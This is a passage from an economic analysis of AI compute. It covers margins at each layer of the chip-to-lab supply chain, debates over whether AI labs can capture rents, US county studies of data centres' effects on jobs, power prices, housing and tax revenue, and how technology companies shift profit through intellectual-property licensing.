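The owner's profit in this example is probably too high. The rents are list prices from October 2025, and Carpinelli and colleagues leave out the cloud company's overheads, software costs, idle hours and failed chips. They also leave out its extra charges for storage and networking, which would raise the profit. The profit would also be higher if owners kept the chips useful for more than four years by moving them to easier work.

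### Margins by layer

The $3 million paid for the server is in turn income for other companies, whose margins differ widely. The most recent figures come from Nvidia's results for the quarter to 25 October 2026 and from the two largest independent labs for the quarter to 30 September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) summarises Anthropic's amended share prospectus. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects press reports of what OpenAI told its investors. For the other layers, the table describes margins without company figures.

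| Layer | Main companies and their home countries | Margins |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (United States) | Nvidia: gross margin 74.8%, operating margin 67% |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | High, because few companies can build or run an advanced plant |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | High while AI chips need more memory than the three can make |
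| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (United States), Alibaba (China) | AI not reported separately; about 80% in the rack example at the lowest quote, before overheads |
| AI labs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (United States), DeepSeek, Alibaba (China), Mistral (France) | Anthropic: operating margin −3%, adjusted 15%; OpenAI: adjusted −109% |

Of each dollar that customers paid Nvidia in the quarter, about 25 cents covered the cost of the products, 8 cents went to research and other operating expenses, and 67 cents was operating profit. TSMC, the memory makers and the assemblers shared the 25 cents, so even if they had no costs, their combined profit would have been less than 40% of Nvidia's. Their share may be growing. Nvidia expects its gross margin to slip to 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and its commitments to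 buy supplies have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion.

Nvidia's operating profit for the quarter was $77.5 billion, nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic ($17.0 billion) and OpenAI ($10 billion).

Both labs' adjusted margins leave out some costs. Anthropic's excludes pay in shares and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic also counts sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Accounting choices like these wouldn't turn OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion into a profit, and for now its investors are paying for part of what its suppliers, staff and users receive.

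Anthropic's figures let us trace a customer's dollar partway down the supply chain. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that the company spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The donation charges took 12 cents and all other costs, including staff, took 33 cents, leaving Anthropic with a loss of 3 cents per dollar.

The split of the 58 cents has to be a guess, because cloud contracts are private and Anthropic doesn't run only on Nvidia's machines. If its compute has the same costs as the rack above and long contracts bring the rent down to $3.3 million a year, about 13 cents pay for the server, 7 cents for the site and the equipment around the server, and 3 cents for electricity and other running costs. The cloud company has the remaining 35 cents to cover its overheads and profit. If it moved the machines to another country, the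 3 cents would move too, and so might some of the 7. The other 48 cents would still go to the same companies.

Those companies' home countries are only a rough guide to where the income ends up. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders, wherever they live, in dividends and share buybacks in the quarter. Companies in one layer also own parts of companies in another. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it compute, and Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, with the same claim on profits as the shares offered to the public. If Anthropic's margin improves because it pays less for compute, some of the gain goes back to the suppliers that own its shares.

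### Will the labs ever keep the rent?

In their May 2026 essay *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect that AI labs will not capture the economic rent. They argue that a lab's customers can leave at once, while its suppliers dominate their own markets. A company using a model through a programming interface can switch to another by changing a setting, whereas people stay on Facebook because their friends are there.

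Open-weight models, which anyone can run, also limit what the labs can charge. In the spring of 2026, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is roughly a word), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. The labs have to spend what they earn on the next model, because the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the labs with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its revenue on staying ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980.

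The suppliers are in a much stronger position. AI chips took 9% of the output of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2025 and should take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027, according to projections the essay cites. Nvidia and the hyperscalers have multi-year contracts for this capacity, and a newcomer couldn't quickly get similar ones. So in the short run the rent goes to TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia.

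Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most of the long-run gain to go to organisations that rearrange their work around AI, because that is the hard part. Their example is a tax authority that wants to detect fraud. Current models can already analyse the files, but officials still have to justify every decision in law and defend it on appeal. A better model would do little to speed that up.

Later results fit the essay's account of the suppliers well. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter and lost money later in the year, as the essay noted the company expected. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by about $4.3 billion, so roughly four-fifths of the extra revenue went to suppliers. About half of the third-quarter compute bill was for capacity rented at short notice, which Anthropic said cost significantly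 more than similar capacity under long contracts. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue growth, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

The argument about prices is weaker if open-weight models fall behind the best ones, because they then put less of a limit on what the labs can charge. In a reply to the essay, a co-author of a European research blueprint that it cites pointed to a US government evaluation and said that Chinese open models seem to be falling further behind. Anthropic also sold $17 billion of AI in a quarter when far cheaper models were on the market, so many customers will pay a good deal for better quality or for a supplier they trust.

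Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack* (2026), agree that selling a model's raw output is a bad business, because several companies offer models of similar quality at similar cost and competition should push the price down to the cost of running them. They point to earlier industries that built expensive infrastructure. In the late 1990s, telecom companies increased their network capacity 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and investors lost around $2 trillion. Airlines typically make net margins of 2–4%.

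They also note that geography doesn't protect AI companies from competition. A railway often had a local monopoly because a shipper in a small town could use only the line that ran there. An AI company can serve almost the whole market from anywhere, and so can its rivals. This is a problem for the labs and for a host country that hopes to charge a premium for its location.

Narayanan and Kapur disagree with Garicano and Saa-Requejo about what the labs will do next. They expect the labs to stop relying on raw output and to sell applications that are hard to leave. Business software has earned gross margins of 75% or more for decades because it is so hard to replace. An AI agent that has worked with every team in a company for two years would hold the documents, the procedures and much of the unwritten knowledge, and the company could hardly replace it. The labs could then charge for the agent's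 work out of labour budgets, which are far bigger than software budgets.

The evidence for this is thinner. ChatGPT, which is an application, has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that most of the revenue now comes from businesses, but these include businesses that buy raw output through an interface. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying over $100,000 a year at the end of September, up from 950 a year earlier. That growth shows demand, but it doesn't show that the customers depend on Anthropic, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) stresses that they can leave at any time. Narayanan and Kapur themselves call it an open question whether several of the labs' strategies will last, and note that Microsoft and Google already sell the office software that AI fits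 into.

One of their calculations makes the labs' position look worse than it is. They estimate that at a net margin of 5%, the industry would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year to recover $4–8 trillion of investment within five years. But companies calculate net profit after subtracting the wear on their equipment as a cost. If the equipment wears out over the same five years, a company that breaks even has recovered its investment.

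Narayanan and Kapur think the compute shortage is temporary, while Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the suppliers' power to last. Even if the shortage ends soon, the labs may keep paying shortage prices for years. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in the first version of the prospectus and found that Anthropic can't cancel contracts making up 70% of that value. If rents fall, the data centre owners will keep collecting the agreed price under those contracts and Anthropic will bear the loss.

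Tully also reports that Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips and install them in data centres that other companies operate. The chips and related equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so the operator has a much smaller business. Part of what the cloud company earns in the rack example would then go to the lab.

### What each outcome means for countries

If compute stays scarce, the rent goes to the owners of chip companies and data centres. Most of these companies are in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, and firms in Japan, the Netherlands and Germany earn good money from supplying the chip plants. A country could earn some of this rent by owning racks. At October 2025 prices, that would have been an excellent investment, provided that its firms could get the chips and find customers willing to pay Amazon's prices. Hosting someone else's racks would have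 brought its residents about $0.2 million a year per rack, plus any tax.

If the shortage ends and models remain interchangeable, prices fall towards cost and owning racks is no longer an advantage. AI becomes cheap, and the countries that gain most are those whose firms and public services use it well. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want Europe and other "middle powers" to prepare for this by improving how their organisations adopt AI and by jointly funding an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. One reader objected that if the labs are already competing their profits away, customers should enjoy the low prices rather than compete. Garicano and Saa-Requejo answer that the shared model is insurance in case one company comes to dominate or a government cuts off access.

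If the labs succeed in locking customers in, the income goes to them and to the established software companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Users elsewhere pay more even if compute is cheap. Local data centres would do little to prevent this, since an agent that holds a Kenyan company's procedures is equally hard to replace whether it runs in Nairobi or Virginia. Narayanan and Kapur recommend rules that let customers move their data and workflows to another supplier, and they want these rules adopted before companies come to depend on one.

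A country can also buy a share of the rent without hosting or building anything, through a public pension fund that holds Nvidia or Anthropic shares. But before Anthropic's share sale, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8–2.0 trillion, between 26 and 30 times its revenue at the third-quarter rate. A fund that buys at such a price pays in advance for the profits it hopes to receive, so it does better than it would with other shares only if Anthropic earns more than investors expect.

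## Studies of places that host data centres

In the accounts above, local suppliers receive about $190,000 a year from a foreign-owned rack. That figure excludes any wider effects on the area, such as an electrical contractor taking on apprentices or neighbours' power bills going up. Economists have looked for such effects mainly in US counties, where companies have opened well over a thousand data centres and the government publishes yearly figures on jobs and pay. These studies are the closest available evidence to an experiment in which chips are moved from one place to another.

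### Counties that were already growing

Job forecasts for a planned data centre often come from an input-output model. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that these models multiply a project's spending by standard ratios of jobs per dollar. The result is an estimate of jobs on the site, at suppliers, and at businesses where these workers spend their wages. The estimate can hardly be negative, because it leaves out what the same workers, land and electricity would have produced without the data centre.

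Comparisons of counties with and without data centres use observed outcomes, but they mislead because companies choose their sites. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, studied 93 counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. Before any of these data centres opened, the typical host county had about eight times as many private jobs as the typical county without one. Its employment had also grown by 13.6% from 2003 to 2007, compared with 7.8% in counties without one. A standard regression estimates that the data centres raised private employment by 15%, but the estimate fell to about 4% when Bahar and Wright adjusted for the earlier growth.

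The study estimated the effect on employment with a synthetic control. For each host county, it took the 200 counties without data centres that were closest in size and found the weighted mix whose employment had moved most like the host's before the opening. The estimated effect is the gap in employment between the host and its mix after the opening. The method fails if a company picks a county because it expects a growth spurt there, since the estimate then attributes that growth to the data centre.

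Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, use an instrument, a factor that made a county more likely to get data centres but affects its economy in no other way. In the May version, they measured each county's distance from a long-distance fibre node and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They multiplied these by the growth of data-centre revenue in China and the rest of the world, which no US county could have influenced.

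The weakness is that foreign growth over a given period is the same for every county, so all the differences between counties come from fibre and colleges, and university cities grew after 1995 for many reasons besides servers.

Alvarez and colleagues have since revised the paper and built a better instrument. Providers laid long-distance fibre along railway lines and similar corridors to avoid negotiating with many separate landowners. The new instrument combines the places where terrain made such routes cheap to build with the points where a data centre can connect to the fibre. It does not systematically predict how counties were doing before the data-centre boom. The estimates would still be biased if warehouses, which also favour flat land on transport corridors, boomed in the same places at the same time.

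The other two studies in the table use difference-in-differences, the before-and-after comparison that Kässi and Lehdonvirta used for data-transfer laws. The method assumes that counties with and without data centres would have grown in parallel if no data centres had been built, which is doubtful given the growth rates above.

### Jobs and pay

The effect sizes for Alvarez and colleagues come from the May version of their paper. Each is the effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of data-centre revenue, or about a 2.7-fold increase in revenue.

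| Study | Comparison | Jobs | Pay | House prices | Electricity prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues | About 3,100 US counties, 1995–2020, by exposure to data-centre growth | +3.9% | Total wages +5.9% | Up by 18% of the 1995 level | Up, but not within states |
| Yue and Zeng | US counties before and after an opening | +3.5% | +5% | – | +5% |
| Bahar and Wright | 93 host counties and their synthetic controls | +4.2% after six years | +2.8% | +2.0%, not significant | – |
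| Hicks and colleagues | 254 Texas counties, 2000–2024 | No lasting effect | – | – | – |

The apparent agreement on jobs among the three national studies is partly a coincidence. In Alvarez and colleagues' data, the revenue measure rose by about 2.5 units in the average county with a data centre. When they replace it with a yes-or-no measure of whether a county has one, the estimated effect on employment is over 17%, more than Bahar and Wright's naive 15%. The May instruments probably still favoured places that would have grown anyway. Comparing counties only with others in the same state reduces the 3.9% estimate to 2.6%, which is no longer statistically significant.

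Their income figures also suggest that a county's population grows more than its residents' incomes do. Total wages on tax returns rise by 5.9%, but the number of returns rises by as much, so wages per return don't change. Income from all sources rises by about 2% per return. By contrast, Bahar and Wright find no effect on population growth, and they conclude that existing residents and commuters took most of the new jobs.

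Bahar and Wright's 4% estimate has problems too. Counties with one large data centre gained 5.8% and counties with several gained 2.5%, although more servers should bring more growth. Differences in county size may explain some of that, and another of their estimators gives 4–5% however many sites a county has. They also assigned made-up opening dates to 300 counties without data centres and applied the same method. After six years, 63% of these counties had a gap, positive or negative, at least as large as the average for counties with data centres. This test compares single counties with an average of many, so it could easily miss a real effect, but it means that no individual county should count on a 4% gain.

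*Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Hicks, Boyce and colleagues, 2026) found a short rise in construction employment in Texas and negligible lasting gains. Texas registers the sites that qualify for tax breaks, which gives the study precise opening dates, as Hicks reports in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*. Bahar and Wright mostly had to use the date when someone first drew the building on OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map. But the Texas study covers only one state, so its sample is smaller and a modest gain would be harder to detect.

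The studies disagree about rural places. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, report that jobs rose by about 4% and wages by about 5.5% in metropolitan counties, with negligible effects elsewhere. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* gives their preferred explanation, which is that cities already have the contractors, engineers and suppliers a data centre needs, while rural sites bring many of them in from outside the county. Unemployment did fall slightly in non-metropolitan counties.

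Bahar and Wright report a larger gain in rural counties (5.6%) than in urban ones (3.3%). But they call a county rural if it had fewer jobs than the median host county, and host counties tend to be big, so many of these counties may be metropolitan by the usual definition. The difference is also only about as large as its standard error. Yue and Zeng's result is the better guide to a remote site.

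An MIT Center for Real Estate study of 1,584 US data centres that opened between 2000 and 2023 found a gain of about 2.74 local jobs per megawatt after three to five years (Corbett, 2026, *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*). A 100 MW site would therefore add around 270 jobs. Many of the jobs are in transport and warehousing, which sell little to data centres. This fits the worry that data centres and warehouses choose the same places, in which case data centres may not have caused all of the gain.

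*New evidence on data center employment effects* (Bahar and Wright, August 2026) compares places where a company built a data centre with places where one was announced and then cancelled. This is a closer match than earlier comparisons because companies had wanted to build in both. Data-processing employment rose by 56% over a decade. Alvarez and colleagues put the industry at less than 1% of county employment, so a 56% rise adds at most about half a percent to a county's jobs.

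Together, these results suggest that a first large data centre raises a county's employment by between zero and about 4%, with remote counties near the bottom of that range.

### Builders, technicians and local firms

Most data centre jobs are in construction. Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, had more than 1,300 construction workers at its peak and now has over 300 operations jobs, according to a photo caption in the trade magazine *Site Selection*. The campus cost more than $2.5 billion, or around $8 million per permanent job. Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* reports that the mayor of De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000 people, expects 150 to 200 jobs.

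Alvarez and colleagues' estimates for construction employment follow the same pattern. The effect is almost 90% smaller in 2020 than in 2005, and it vanishes when they compare counties within a state. Bahar and Wright instead found construction employment still 11% higher after six years. About half of their host counties went on to get more large data centres, which created more construction work. A county therefore needs a steady supply of new sites to sustain construction jobs.

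The best reason to want a data centre that somebody else owns would be its spillovers to the local economy. Bahar and Wright found such spillovers only around hyperscale sites. Employment in the information sector, which covers software, telecoms and data processing, rose by 43% in counties with these sites but not in counties where colocation companies rent out space. They think hyperscalers attract fibre contractors and firms that manage computer systems.

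The 43% comes to about 290 jobs in the median hyperscale county. Such a county has four large facilities, each with 50 to 200 staff according to industry sources, so the operators' own technicians could account for all 290. Bahar and Wright argue against this because data processing makes up only a small part of the information sector. But their follow-up, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), traced most of the gain to a category called "other information services". For most of the period, that category covered web search and internet publishing, the main businesses of Google and Meta, so it may include some of their data-centre staff.

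The number of information-sector workplaces also rose, by 26%, which suggests that some new firms arrived. That estimate is based on 12 counties, and Bahar and Wright call the information-sector result their least settled finding.

### Electricity, houses and water

Yue and Zeng found that, in the areas where they could measure the effect cleanly, electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data centre opened. Suppose a county has 40,000 households that each pay $1,500 a year for power. A 5% rise would cost them $3 million a year in total, equal to the salaries of 40 technicians earning $75,000 each.

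Alvarez and colleagues' coefficient for electricity prices is 0.009, which probably means a rise of 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour rather than 0.9%. Their average price change from 1995 to 2020 is 0.038 on the same scale, which matches the US increase of nearly 4 cents but not the percentage increase of more than 50%. A rise of 0.9 cents would be close to a tenth of the 2020 price. However, the effect disappears when they compare counties in the same state, and in the revised paper it appears only late.

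*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) compares states and finds the opposite effect. Doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowers residential electricity prices by 3.5%, though the effect takes time to appear. This can happen because much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power stations. A large new customer helps cover those fixed costs if the grid has spare capacity, but if the grid is full, the utility has to build more and other customers may pay for part of it.

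The second case now looks more common. In the PJM grid region, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Bahar and Wright attribute nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centres, or about $125 per person if customers end up paying all of it. Most of those people live nowhere near a data centre. A study that compares counties can easily miss this cost, because the comparison counties on the same grid pay it too.

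Alvarez and colleagues estimated in May that house prices rise by 18% of their 1995 level, or by 14% in comparisons within states. Bahar and Wright found a rise of 2%, which they could not distinguish from zero. The larger figures probably include some growth that university cities would have had anyway. Higher house prices also move money from tenants and first-time buyers to owners, and they make the county as a whole no richer unless outsiders buy the houses.

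The revised paper also covers water, and finds that public water systems in counties with more data-centre growth keep withdrawing more. Annual totals understate the problem because, as Han, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, data centres need most of their cooling water on the hottest days, when many local systems have no capacity left. Operators that can't get the water have to use cooling methods that take more electricity, so in a town short of both, easing one shortage worsens the other.

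Some of the damage from data centres reaches people further away. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates the harm from air pollution and greenhouse gases at around $25 billion, about 5% of the industry's GDP, with 30% of that harm in Texas and Virginia. Muller's preliminary comparison suggests that the harm due to AI is small compared with AI's potential productivity gains. But those gains go to users, while people downwind of a power station breathe the smoke whether or not they use AI.

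### What local governments collect

Data centres can bring their hosts substantial tax revenue. *Data Centers & the Local Economy*, an AIER page that makes the case for data centres, reports that they provide 38% of general-fund revenue in Loudoun County, northern Virginia, on about 4% of its land. It also shows the county's tax on land and buildings falling from $1.145 to $0.805 per $100 of value between 2016 and 2025, which saves about $2,400 a year on a $700,000 house. Rising house prices also made it easier to cut the rate, so the reduction isn't entirely due to data centres.

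Virginia's counties can tax a data centre's computers as well as its building. Suppose a county charges 4% a year on the current value of equipment, which is close to the rates in northern Virginia. If the $3 million server in the rack example loses a quarter of its original value each year, the county collects $300,000 over four years, or $75,000 a year. If the rack's electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, it draws about 150 kilowatts, so a 100 MW site could hold some 670 racks. The owner would pay about $50 million a year in equipment tax. The 270 jobs that the MIT rate implies would pay about $22 million a year in wages, at $80,000 each.

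Counties that write equipment down faster collect less tax, and the revenue lasts only while the owner keeps buying new chips. Still, the tax goes to the place where the chips are, whoever owns them, and the host government sets the rate. Prince William County, Loudoun's neighbour, raised its tax on data-centre computers from $2.15 to $3.70 per $100 of value in 2024, when it already had many sites that would be hard to move.

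Before a data centre is built, its owner has more bargaining power than the government hoping to host it. At least 35 US states offer tax breaks for data centres, and single packages often exceed $100 million. Virginia's sales-tax exemption alone cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, so taxpayers across the state pay for part of Loudoun's gains. The legislature's research agency estimated in 2024 that data centres support about 74,000 jobs in Virginia. Even if all of them depended on the exemption, the state would be giving up more than $21,000 per job each year. Hicks and colleagues expect the incentives in Texas to cost $9 billion by 2030 and call them an inefficient way to create local jobs.

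It is doubtful that state incentives attract any data centres. Bahar and Wright estimate that these incentives are worth about 2% of construction investment in the median hyperscale county, too little to outweigh power, land and fibre. Their estimate for colocation counties is 62%, but it is less reliable because they divide each state's total subsidy among its host counties instead of using the actual deals. A county with a few small buildings may therefore be credited with money that went to a campus elsewhere. Bahar and Wright also can't determine which data centres would have been built without the subsidy.

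Places that can supply electricity are now in a better position to bargain with developers. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) describes the usual deal as quick, secretive and of little lasting use to the region. It argues that because developers are competing for large sites, permits and grid connections, regions can ask them to make other investments too. *Data Centers Are Reshaping Communities. Can Their Revenues Support Housing Affordability?* (Su, 2026) suggests spending some of the tax revenue from data centres on housing, since existing sites will probably keep paying it.

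### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is thin, and most of it describes complaints. *Where cloud meets cement* (2025) collects several, including pressure on London's grid that held up new housing, Dutch data centres on land that other industries could have used, and data centres competing for water in water-scarce parts of Chile and Mexico. In Querétaro, Mexico, a community representative interviewed for a Pulitzer Center article was surprised to learn that the Microsoft data centre next door needs water. Some people in the area go days without water. The article is good evidence of how little the neighbours knew, but it doesn't establish that the data centre caused the shortage.

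Google's planned data centre in Santiago, Chile, is an example of Han and colleagues' trade-off. After an environmental court questioned the data centre's water use, Google said in 2024 that it would redesign the site to use air cooling.

Ireland has good figures on the resources its data centres use. They took 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office. No one knows what Ireland would look like without them, because no other small country resembles it closely enough to serve as its synthetic control.

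The most useful cases for poorer countries would be Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and Guizhou, a poor inland province that China's government chose as a data-centre hub, but published figures for both mostly cover investment and megawatts. Chinese economists have compared cities in the national "big data" pilot zones, of which Guizhou was the first, with cities outside them. The zones also get subsidies, recruitment schemes and government data projects, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the data centres.

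Until someone does that work, the closest stand-in for a poor host country is probably a rural US county, which also has to bring in specialists and equipment from elsewhere. A poor country might do worse than the county because it lacks a rich country's grid, courts and labour market. It might also do better, because engineers can't move abroad for a job as easily as Americans can move to the next state, and a country with few skilled jobs gains more from each new one.

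### From a county to a country

A county study compares the host with other places, so it can't show whether the whole country gains, because some of the new jobs may have come from elsewhere. Bahar and Wright found that counties next to hyperscale hosts gained slightly for a few years. They also found a gain of 1.7% across commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market. The average zone has a little over twice as many jobs as the average host county, so a 1.7% gain in the zone is nearly as many jobs as a 4.2% gain in the county. This is decent evidence that the host counties' gains didn't come at the expense of the surrounding region, but it doesn't show whether they drew workers from farther away, such as electricians who would otherwise have wired a factory in a distant state.

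These studies mostly exclude profits, but nearly all the owners live outside the host county, so the income and wage figures still show roughly what residents get when outsiders own the machines. Unlike a county, a country may be able to tax part of the owner's profit.

These studies also mostly cover older data centres, which mainly ran websites, storage and office software. Alvarez and colleagues' estimates stop at 2020 and the MIT data at 2023. Bahar and Wright's data run to 2024, but they include six years of follow-up only for counties whose first site opened by 2018.

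AI sites are bigger, which could mean larger local effects. Bahar and Wright found a 6.4% gain in counties whose first site opened between 2015 and 2019, against 2.9% for earlier ones, and they suggest that the growing size of facilities explains the difference. But megawatts are a poor guide to jobs. Racks in older data centres typically draw less than 10 kilowatts each, while the AI rack above draws about 150, so a technician who looks after racks will cover far more megawatts at an AI site. The MIT figure of 2.74 jobs per megawatt is therefore probably too high for AI sites. Training also needs no customers nearby, which Hicks and colleagues think is the likely reason that even the large Texas sites attracted no technology firms.

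## Profit data: where technology companies book their earnings

Tax on the owner's profit could be the host country's largest gain from a foreign-owned rack, but only if the owner recorded all its profit there. Technology companies rarely do that. Many use profit shifting, recording profit in low-tax countries where little of the activity that earned it took place.

### How a licence moves profit

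Unlike a factory, a patent, a program or a trained model can be used in every country at once. Dyrda, Hong and Steinberg (2022), in *A Macroeconomic Perspective on Taxing Multinational Enterprises*, base their account of profit shifting on this difference. A company does its research at home and lets its foreign subsidiaries use the results. Tax rules treat each subsidiary as a separate business, so each one owes a licence fee to whichever part of the group legally owns the idea. If the group transfers ownership to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, that subsidiary receives the fees.

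Suppose a German firm pays $100 for an AI assistant from a US company. The assistant runs on servers in the Netherlands, and the company holds the foreign rights to its software in Ireland. With invented amounts, the money could flow like this:

| Part of the group | Receives | Pays out | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre company, Netherlands | $21 from the sales company | $20 for power, staff and wear on the machines | $1 |
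| Marketing company, Germany | $10.50 from the sales company | $10 for staff and offices | $0.50 |
| Sales company, Ireland | $100 from the customer | $31.50 to the two companies above, a $60 licence fee and $3.50 of its own costs | $5 |
| Rights company, Ireland | $60 licence fee | $20 to the US parent for research | $40 |

The US parent spends its $20 on research and records no profit on the sale, so the company books $45 of its $46.50 total profit in Ireland. Moving the servers from the Netherlands to Kenya would shift $1 of profit, while transferring the rights from Ireland to the United States would shift $40 without relocating any server or engineer.

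*Microsoft's Irish subsidiaries paid close to $50bn in dividends to parent* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a real chain of this kind, based on Microsoft's Irish accounts for the year to June 2025. Microsoft's Irish sales company, which serves Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, took in $93.1 billion and made $5.2 billion before tax. A second Irish company, which holds the rights, received $76 billion in royalties. It had 1,463 staff, paid $5.4 billion in corporation tax and made $36 billion after tax. A holding company then paid $48 billion in dividends to the US parent.

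The rights company's costs were about $35 billion, of which only $0.3 billion was for its own staff. Much of the rest probably paid for research elsewhere in the group.

The main legal check on these payments is the arm's-length principle, under which companies in a group must charge each other what unrelated companies would. This works for steel or office cleaning, which have market prices. The foreign rights to Windows have no such price because they aren't sold on an open market, so tax officials and companies argue over estimates, sometimes for decades. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 discloses that the US tax authority is seeking another $28.9 billion, plus penalties and interest, for 2004 to 2013, mainly over such prices, a claim Microsoft disputes.

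Dyrda and colleagues argue that profit shifting also has a benefit, because it raises the after-tax return on research and so leads companies to do more research. In their simulations, a package of international reforms cuts profit shifting by more than two-thirds but lowers North American GDP by 0.17%. The incentive is plausible, but the size of the loss depends on the model.

### Finding the shifted profit

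Companies don't report how much profit they shift, so researchers look for profit that is out of proportion to local activity. Gidron, Wier and Zucman compare profits with wages in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*. In Ireland in 2015, local companies made about 50 cents of profit per dollar of wages, and foreign-owned companies made about $8. The foreign figure fell to $6.67 by 2023. The method assumes that foreign companies would have the same ratio of profits to wages as local ones if they shifted nothing. At the 2015 local ratio, a foreign company that pays $10 million in wages and records $66.7 million of profit in Ireland would have shifted $61.7 million there.

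On this measure, multinationals shifted $1,038 billion to tax havens in 2023, or 34% of the profits they made outside their home countries. Ireland received the most, $184 billion. Governments lost the equivalent of 7.6% of the corporate tax they collected, and Germany lost 34%.

The researchers class a country as a haven partly because its foreign companies are unusually profitable, so the wage comparison is bound to show some excess profit there. Balance-of-payments records, which track payments between countries, offer a more independent check. In 2015, royalties, fees and interest flowing from high-tax countries to havens were $649 billion above normal, close to the $616 billion of excess profit in the havens.

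Country-by-country reports, in which large companies list their profits, taxes and staff in each place, allow a more direct comparison. *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting* (Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman, 2026) uses them to study US multinationals. In 2019, these companies booked profits of $2.2 million per employee in havens such as Bermuda, where little production takes place, and paid an effective tax rate of 1.4%. In larger havens such as Ireland and Singapore, they booked $470,000 per employee and paid 8.3%.

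Adding up the profits of a group's companies can count the same money twice. In the year to June 2024, Microsoft's rights company made $33.9 billion before tax and the holding company above it made $22.8 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft Irish dividends top $41bn* (2025). Most of the holding company's income was dividends from the rights company, so adding the two profits to get $56.7 billion would overstate the real profit by most of the $22.8 billion.

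Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, argue that influential estimates of profit shifting were too high because researchers misread how US statistics treat affiliates that a parent owns through other affiliates. The criticism was serious, and newer work accounts for it. Gidron and Zucman's team relies on national accounts and surveys of foreign affiliates, which it says don't count profits twice. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues scale down the country-by-country totals and also use a survey measure that excludes income from owning other companies. On that conservative measure, US companies still book around 45% of their foreign profits in havens, compared with about 55% on the broadest measure.

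The corrected figures also allow a test of the 2017 US tax reform, which cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and was meant to discourage profit shifting. Between 2017 and 2020, the share of US companies' profits booked abroad fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, to about 27%. Havens' share of those foreign profits stayed at around half, though havens had only 4–9% of the companies' foreign employees and 18–23% of their foreign buildings and equipment.

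Gidron and colleagues put the haven share for US companies at 41% in 2023. This is lower than the other study's figure partly because they count only the profit that local wages can't explain. Their series also shows a real decline, from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2021, after the other study's data end. In dollars, US companies shifted about as much in 2023 as in 2016, while their other foreign profits grew.

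Much of the drop in profits booked abroad came from six large companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Facebook, that brought intellectual property back to the United States. Changing the legal owner was enough to move the profit. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors that it now licensed from the United States the intellectual property it had previously licensed from Bermuda, and that this raised its US income. Ireland was closing the loophole behind the Bermuda arrangement at the same time, so the US reform was not the only cause.

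### Ireland

Foreign multinationals booked just under $300 billion of profit in Ireland in 2025, according to *The U.S. Corporate Tax Base That Now Resides in Ireland*, an analysis by Setser and Weilandt published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Drug companies account for much of it, but Microsoft and Apple are among the largest of these multinationals.

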